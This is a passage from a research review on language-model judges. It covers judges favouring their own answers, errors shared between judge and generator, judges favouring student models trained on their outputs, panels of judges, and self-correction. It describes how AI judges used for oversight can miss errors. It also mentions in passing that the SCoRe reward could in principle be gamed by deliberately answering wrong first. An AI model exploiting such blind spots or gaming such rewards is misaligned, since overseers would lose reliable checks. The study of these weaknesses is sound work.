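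A second experiment fits neither explanation well. The judge paraphrased its rival's answer, so both answers were in the judge's style. This should have weakened self-preference, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Roytburg and colleagues' results on the same kind of question support this for two smaller judges, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured other models' wrong answers at least as much as their own. Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, still favoured its own wrong answers by 6.5 points.

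Style also appears to affect which answer a judge prefers. When Mahbub and Feng attached the judge's own explanation to the rival's correct answer, the three strongest of their five main judges became more likely to pick that answer. But a strong judge's explanation may also be more persuasive, so the effect may not be due purely to authorship.

Restyling code gave similar results. In cases where Llama 3.3 70B's program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, restyling Llama's program raised Llama's judging accuracy from 23% to 55%. Its self-recognition stayed at about 14%, so a fall in self-recognition can't have caused the improvement.

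Some of models' apparent preference for their own style may be a taste they share with other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed five models' choices between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time. After adjustment for each writer's general appeal and each judge's preference for model-written text, judges chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. That difference is within the margin of error, but the study would probably not have detected an effect smaller than about three points.

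Hiding names therefore prevents the effect of an explicit "own" label, but judges can still respond to the style and content of unlabelled answers. Revealing names may also have little effect on a judge that can't identify its own, which could help explain why Ansari and colleagues found slightly less bias when they revealed them.

### Recognition in newer models

Tests of recognition give conflicting results because they use different tasks. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models had to name the author of a text from a list of all ten, they were correct about 10% of the time, the same as chance. On the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers were GPT or Claude models, though those models had written only 40% of the texts.

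That task requires a model to recognize its own name as well as its own writing. GPT-5 sometimes rejected the answer "gpt-5" on the grounds that the model had not been released. But the models also did poorly when asked only whether they had written a text. They averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". Bai and colleagues doubt that such a weak ability is the main cause of self-preference.

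St. Amand and colleagues tested whether 21 models could recognize their own text in summaries, conversation, safety questions and programming. Models often identified their own text when they saw it beside an alternative. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached about 80% accuracy or more on all four tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B fell below chance on several. When models saw only one text at a time, accuracy was closer to chance and few were reliable.

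Self-recognition also rose with a model's Chatbot Arena rating, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.80 across the four tasks. Much of this is because models claim as their own whichever text they think is better. A strong model that does this is usually right, since its own text usually is better, and a weak model is usually wrong.

St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would do against an author with the same rating. Seventeen of the 23 model configurations still scored clearly above chance, so differences in quality don't fully explain the results. But these adjusted scores barely rise with model strength. Their correlation with the model's own rating, calculated from the study's figures, is only about 0.13 for pairs and −0.1 for single texts. Llama 3.1 8B has an adjusted score of 64%, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1 and 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a third format, which presented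 both texts as the model's earlier replies, the correlation was about 0.38, but with only 12 models, that could be due to chance.

Stronger models are therefore better at recognising their own text in terms of raw accuracy, but there is little evidence that they are better after accounting for quality. Stronger judges are also not always more partial to their own answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *UDA* that, on a set of difficult user requests, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, while the cheaper GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher. Where self-preference does grow with model size, as in the Qwen2.5 family, greater confidence in wrong answers is at least as plausible a cause as better self-recognition.

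## Errors that judge and judged share

A judge has a blind spot when it accepts a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake itself. This can happen without favouritism, such as a judge's preference for its own answers. Favouritism depends on who wrote the answer or how it is written, so a judge with no connection to the generator can avoid it. Replacing the judge helps with a blind spot only if the new judge makes different mistakes, whether or not it is connected to the generator.

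Roytburg and colleagues subtracted such mistakes to isolate self-preference, but for anyone relying on the judge, they are still errors that go through unnoticed.

### How often two models err together

Suppose a generator and a judge each get 10% of items wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of items. More generally, with error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the errors:

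share both get wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With both error rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Items both get wrong | Share of the generator's mistakes that the judge also makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |

Greater accuracy limits how many mistakes the judge and generator can share, because they can't share more than the more accurate model makes. But a rise in the correlation between their errors can cancel out this gain. If both error rates fell from 10% to 5% while the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.6, the share of items both models get wrong would fall only from 3.25% to 3.1%, and the judge would make 62% of the generator's remaining mistakes.

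### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures similarity with CAPA, a statistic that uses the same formula as kappa but defines observed and chance agreement differently.

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, if each picks options with the probabilities it assigns to them. Chance agreement is the same probability calculated as if each model gave the right option its own average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. For two models that give the right option 50% on average on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.33. If their observed agreement is 0.50, their CAPA is (0.50 − 0.33)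 / (1 − 0.33), or 0.25. CAPA counts two models that pick different wrong options as disagreeing, whereas some simpler measures only record that both were wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and on all 14 subjects within one of them. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions. It did not appear with one alternative measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy. The more accurate models differ from the less accurate ones in size, generation and training, so the trend can't be attributed to any one of these.

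The researchers then had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After the researchers adjusted for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.65. The correlation was lower for larger judges in the Qwen and Llama families, but the same for both Gemma judges.

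Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' tendency to prefer candidates like themselves. But blind spots alone could produce this pattern, because a judge that accepts its own mistakes as correct will most overrate models that make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. The "judge" never saw any text, so favouritism could not affect the results. Each judge still overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

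The main measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. The table shows how many percentage points this agreement rises with each of three characteristics of a pair.

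| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On HELM, which includes leading commercial models, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer. Kim and colleagues found similar results when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, but that evidence is weaker because they measured each model's error against their own ratings. Any quirk in those ratings would show up as an error shared by every model.

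### Shared blind spots or hard questions?

Models might also make the same mistakes because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and a model that errs picks the tempting one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. When two unconnected models both err, they would then pick the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²), which is more than the HELM average. This could also explain why agreement on errors rises with accuracy, if weak models guess while stronger ones narrow the choice to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one.

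Variation in item difficulty has a similar effect. If two models are always right on 80% of items and each independently gets half of the rest wrong, each has an error rate of 10%. Both are wrong on 5% of items, so their errors have a correlation of 0.44.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave them to future work. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same in each group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. They concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend.

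*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), a later study that shares an author with Kim and colleagues' paper, casts doubt on that. It used a standard statistical model from educational testing to predict each answer from the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, then measured how correlated the language models' remaining errors were. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the correlations on both leaderboards, and some became slightly negative.

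That doesn't show that the models are independent, because the difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers. If every model misses a question because of the same blind spot, the question appears hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which looked uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when models from other companies were added. They conclude that the HELM data can't establish whether the models are independent. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, which suggests that some shared error is real.

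The cause of a shared error affects the remedy, though not how many mistakes the judge misses. A more capable judge may solve a hard question, but a blind spot that comes from similar training calls for a judge with different training.

Recent commercial models show much higher correlations. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.56, and erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula above, when one judge errs, another would also err about 60% of the time. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy with an error correlation of 0.20.

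When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among six commercial judges hardly changed. But they estimated difficulty from the small models' errors, which correlated with the commercial judges' errors at only 0.07. Small models evidently get different questions wrong than Opus 5 does, so this adjustment couldn't remove much of the correlation.

Wrong labels are another possible cause. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 3% of items. Every judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, because judges that answered correctly would all be marked wrong on the mislabeled items. A blinded review in *JEV-as-a-Judge* found wrong labels in another benchmark, JudgeBench. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the labels at random and found little change, but they did this with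 the small models, which already disagree with so many labels that a few more make little difference. The figure of 0.56 may therefore overstate how many real mistakes the strongest judges share.

### Reading a model's internal states

A model's internal activations sometimes contain information that its answers leave out, so two models might make the same mistake in their text but not in their activations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this on claims from five datasets, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They compared each model's yes-or-no verdict on a claim with the verdict of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They counted how often two models accepted the same false claim.

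Text verdicts say "yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did.

| | Text verdicts | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that both models accept | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Probes shared fewer mistakes because they made fewer, and their errors were no more independent than the models'. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models had no training for the task. The models gave their verdicts without reasoning. They judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors might be more correlated when models judge each other's answers instead.

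Some shared errors can be detected without labels. "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" can't both be true, so if two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. Depending on the dataset, this check exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the adjusted text verdicts and 5% to 77% of those in the probes. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because without labels these look the same as correct answers.

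Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find shared errors among the claims that both models accepted. It ranked a shared error above a true claim 82% of the time on familiar datasets, but only about 65% of the time on new ones. The detector did no better with both models' activations than with those of the more informative model alone, so it was picking up signs of each model's own errors, not of a connection between them.

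### Judges and the models trained on their answers

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, then use the larger model as the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour the models trained on their answers. This bias is closer to favouritism than to a failure to notice errors. It is harder to detect than a judge's preference for its own answers because developers seldom disclose where their training data came from.

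Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate "student" copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. The three large models then judged the students against one another. If GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The leakage score is the average of the two judges' excesses, each measured on the judge's own student.

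With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o paired with Gemini, 16.4% for Llama paired with Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama. The score measures how far two judges differ and can't show which of them is biased, so the near-zero result may mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

The next table shows how the GPT-4o and Gemini score changed with the link between the judge and the source of the training data.

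| Link between judge and data source | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data source had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same company, older generation | 2.8% |

The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker, and less consistent verdicts would lower the score even if their preferences were just as similar to those of the newer models.

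Students that imitated a model's answers had a leakage score of 23.6%, compared with 5.2% for students that learned only from its preference labels. AI feedback therefore appears to pass on much less of a judge's taste than imitation does. Smaller students produced more leakage, perhaps because they pick up a teacher's formatting more easily than its knowledge.

Judges couldn't reliably identify their students' answers, so explicit recognition is an unlikely cause of leakage. The answers did carry distinctive features, since a small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% with the original style removed and to 9.8% with the original format removed. Leakage was higher on subjective tasks such as writing and lowest on questions with definite answers,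 such as mathematics, where blind spots matter most.

Comparisons with human labels support the finding. When GPT-4 judged pairs in which one answer came from a related student model, it wrongly favoured the student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other model. Asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced the gap only to 15.6 points. Correcting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3 points, but this correction requires knowing which models learned from the judge.

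### Panels of different judges

A panel of judges from different developers can dilute favouritism, but whether it catches more mistakes depends on how far the members' errors overlap.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three datasets, they had to decide how sentences related to one another, and the label was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth test used RewardBench pairs. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

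effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

On the first dataset, MNLI, the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
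| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with its best judge is a strict test, since nobody can identify that judge without labels. On MNLI, the average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. This gain fits the 2024 proposal that promoted panels, which compared them with the average judge, according to Kohli. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes.

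Drawing the judges from different model families did little to make their errors less correlated. The average correlation was only 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely helped. Having the judges reason before giving a verdict slightly raised the correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered panel accuracy, to 69.2%. Panels of people made less correlated errors, and Kohli estimates that they provided about twice as many effective votes as the model panels.

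Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families can make their errors less correlated without much reducing the share of false claims that both accept. With one type of probe, the error correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing judges by their measured accuracy and how much their errors overlap should help more than choosing them by developer.

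Mixing strong and weak judges makes a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six commercial ones, the number of effective votes on RewardBench doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons where the commercial judges had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%, compared with 68.0% for the panel of three. Each test had only 300 to 400 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance, but they fit the explanation that a weak judge's independent vote helps only if it is right often enough.

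Shared errors can also make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but far fewer independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of RewardBench and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one set of answers. In 28% of the samples, the result was significant when every vote counted separately but not when each pair counted once.

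## Self-correction without outside feedback

A panel can catch a mistake that one of its members would miss, but when a model checks its own answer, whatever caused the mistake may also hide it. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own answer without tools, hints or outside feedback. Suppose a model tells the traveller in the earlier example that the train arrives at 17:15, then changes the time to 17:25 when asked to review its answer. That correction is intrinsic unless the model looked up a timetable, ran a program to do the sum, learned from an answer key that 17:15 was wrong or read another model's critique, because each of these adds new information.

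In early tests, models usually became less accurate when they revised their answers without outside feedback. Models trained to reason now correct many of their own mistakes as they write, but asking a strong model to review a finished answer can still make the answer worse.

### When revision raises accuracy

Suppose a model's starting accuracy is A. When it revises, it repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share h of its right ones:

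new accuracy = A + (1 − A) × r − A × h

Revision helps only if (1 − A)r is greater than Ah, which means that r / h must be greater than A / (1 − A).

| Starting accuracy | How many times larger than h the repair rate r must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then reviews its answers. If it fixes 30% of the wrong answers, it gains 30 correct ones. If it also changes 4% of the right answers to wrong ones, it loses 36, so its accuracy falls. For self-correction to help, a strong model therefore has to leave almost all its right answers alone. It also has fewer mistakes to fix, and these are probably on hard questions, so it may fix a smaller share of them.

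More rounds of revision don't solve this problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that if r and h stay constant across rounds, accuracy moves towards r / (r + h), wherever it starts. With r at 20% and h at 5%, the limit is 80%, so one round would raise one model's accuracy from 60% to 65% but lower another's from 90% to 87.5%. The formula closely matched the results of five rounds of revision by older models such as Llama 3 8B.

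A high repair rate alone doesn't show that a model can find its mistakes. A model that ignored its first answer and solved every problem again would correct some wrong answers by chance and replace some right ones with wrong ones, and its average accuracy would stay the same.

### The answer key in early studies

Several studies in 2023 reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these gains had relied on answer keys. The methods behind those gains checked each answer against the key and stopped revising once it was right, so they could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of revision.

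| Model and questions | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The answer key is especially helpful on the common-sense questions because they are multiple choice with five options. A model that knows its first answer is wrong has four options left, and two different random guesses would find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

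Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 often abandoned a right answer for a wrong option that also seemed relevant. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. After one round of self-correction on the mathematics questions, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify its answer. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo kept their first answers more often than the two weaker models, but still lost accuracy overall.

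Huang and colleagues also pointed out that revision needs to beat other uses of the same computation. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to the mathematics questions. After nine responses, the copies were 83.0% accurate, while a majority vote among nine separate answers was 88.2% accurate.

A poor first prompt can also make revision look useful. In one task, a model had to write text containing certain words. With the original study's prompts, revision raised its score from 53.0 to 61.1. With a clearer first prompt, it scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

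*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems across the research published up to May 2024. In some studies of harmful answers, for instance, the first prompt hadn't asked for a harmless answer, so the model could improve simply by following the second prompt. A comparison is also unfair if the model can search the web only when revising, because it could have searched before answering. Running a program to find its errors is fairer, because the model can't run the program before writing it.

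Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct their own answers on general tasks. Prompting alone did work on some tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model can check a list of politicians born in New York one birthplace at a time. Revision also worked when models received reliable outside feedback, such as test results, or had been trained extensively to give feedback.

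### Finding a mistake and fixing it

The models in these early studies may have been better at fixing mistakes than at finding them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested the two abilities separately on 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2. The problems included sorting words and tracking objects that change places. Human annotators, who agreed almost perfectly on the tasks they labelled, marked the first wrong step in most solutions, and a program marked the rest.

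GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the step with the mistake, but even with its best prompting method it was right on only 52.9% of the solutions. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. It rewrote that step until it produced a different one, then continued from there. Depending on the task, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers and made 0% to 11% of its right answers wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) When it restarted from a random step instead, it corrected 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of the right ones wrong.

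The error's location was outside information, so this wasn't intrinsic self-correction. PaLM 2 also didn't have to understand the error, because a fresh attempt at the step was often enough. Even with this help, revision on the object-tracking task corrected 43.9% of PaLM 2's wrong answers but made 6.7% of its right ones wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 87%, a rough estimate because the sample contained only 45 right answers.

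### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit in teaching models to revise by having them imitate examples in which a wrong answer becomes a right one. Some of the trained models left their first answers almost unchanged. Others learned to fix the mistakes in the training examples, but not the new ones they made after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed, because a model can get just as much reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it.

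Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore improve only by changing its answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the second also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

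The reward adds α when the model corrects a wrong answer and subtracts α when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, which gives a wrong answer followed by a right one more total reward than two right answers. A model could therefore in principle increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong. This doesn't seem to have happened, since first-answer accuracy in mathematics was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

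The answer key determines the rewards during training, but the finished model revises without it. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash in mathematics and Gemini 1.0 Pro in programming.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Mathematics, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
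| Programming, original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Programming, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

In mathematics, the largest change was that the model revised fewer correct answers into wrong ones. It still corrected only a small share of its wrong answers, and at the new rates, revision would stop helping once about 86% of its first answers were correct.

SCoRe also improved accuracy more than majority voting alone. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting among 32 separate answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 answers and revising each once before the vote raised it by 10.5 points.

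### Corrections within one answer

Reasoning models write out their working at length and often go back over a step before answering, without a separate request to revise. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by planting mistakes. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model changed a number, an operation or a phrase, and the first model then continued as if it had written the mistake. In a second test, each model continued a solution that another model had started. The table gives accuracy on school mathematics for five of the seven models.

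| Model | No planted mistake | Mistake in its own working | Mistake in another model's working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 39.0% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered from most of the planted mistakes. Llama and Qwen, which had no special training in reasoning, recovered from some, so Silver and colleagues suggest that such training strengthens an ability models already have. QwQ did well only when continuing its own reasoning, apparently because another model's style didn't trigger checking.

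Models without this training often fix a mistake in a user's text but miss the same mistake in their own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical mistakes in both positions and measured the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after a mistake in the model's own text / accuracy after the same mistake in the user's text)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 also had one. On trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, it reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the mistake was in the user's text, but only 42.7% of the time when the mistake was in its own.

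Part of this gap may arise because a model has to reply to a user but can stop when its own text already ends with an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake prevents that, and it reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On school mathematics problems, the 14 models' average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, not far below the 88.1% they reached when the mistake was in the user's text.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-14B, which can run with reasoning on or off. After a mistake in its own text, it was right 11.7% of the time with reasoning off, 84.3% with reasoning on, and 86.8% with reasoning off but "Wait" added. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training data, which rarely contain corrections, while reasoning data contain many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning dataset reduced its blind spot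 by 76%.

Planted mistakes are probably easier to fix than real ones, since the model usually knows how to do the step correctly. Tsui showed models with 7 or 8 billion parameters their own real mistakes, presented as a user's text, and the models reached the right answer only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Most of these mistakes evidently came from something harder to fix than a reluctance to self-correct.

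### Results by task

More recent models can improve their answers by revising them in a separate round, especially when the answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then review their answers. One task, SAT, was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The other questions came from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

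| Task | Average gain in points | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 17.5 | 3.0 to 30.3 |
| BBEH, open-ended | 6.0 | 1.4 to 11.7 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 1.8 | −1.3 to 5.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 4.0 | 1.2 to 7.0 |

Ease of checking also seemed to matter within BBEH. Two language-model judges rated how easily each task's answers could be checked, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with the gain from revision. Models gained little or nothing on film recommendations, where there isn't much to check.

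The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less impressive than they look. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it started with so few right answers. If the questions have about five options each, random guessing would score around 20%, and the four of five models that started below that could improve just by switching answers at random.

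Revision also had mixed effects in word games. It raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's Wordle score from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first turn. But in Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with majority voting, so some of these gains may come from the extra computation.

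### Do newer models repair more or spoil less?

Stronger models may correct a smaller share of their mistakes because the mistakes they still make are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports this pattern for three older models on school mathematics. DeepSeek-Chat, which was 94% accurate, corrected 16.7% of its mistakes, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Claude 3 Haiku. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes, so the difference could be due to chance. Li asked the models to revise only wrong answers, so the study didn't measure how many right answers they would have changed to wrong ones.

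The results from Stav and colleagues allow both rates to be calculated for more recent models.

| Model | Repaired, BBEH open-ended | Spoiled, BBEH open-ended | Repaired, BBEH multiple choice | Spoiled, BBEH multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 15% | 24% | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 24% | 20% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 24% | 25% | 27% | 23% |
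| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9% | 0.5% | 25% | 3.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate of the five models, changed by far the fewest right answers to wrong ones, but it didn't clearly correct more of its wrong answers than the others did. It may have corrected its easier mistakes before giving its first answer. Flash Lite is a later but smaller Google model, so being newer doesn't explain Gemini 3 Pro Preview's advantage. The study doesn't include successive generations of comparable models, so it can't show how either rate changes between generations.

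Reasoning models don't necessarily have low spoil rates either. Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested four models on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The counts below are the results on 98 problems after a plain request to revise.

| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
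|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 8 of 60 | 22 of 38 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 11 of 81 | 9 of 17 | 19 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 85 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 85 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 83 | 5 of 15 | 25 of 83 | 63 |

o3-mini corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than GPT-4o did, and changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But o3-mini had a net loss of three right answers while GPT-4o had a net gain of two, because o3-mini started with far more right answers. DeepSeek-R1 changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones, although checking a solution to this game takes only simple arithmetic. It had recovered from most of the mistakes that Silver and colleagues inserted into its reasoning, so correcting a mistake midway and leaving a right answer unchanged appear to be different skills.

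There is better evidence that stronger models change fewer right answers to wrong ones when they review finished work than that they correct more mistakes. Correction improves most clearly within a single answer, where reasoning makes a large difference even with the same model.

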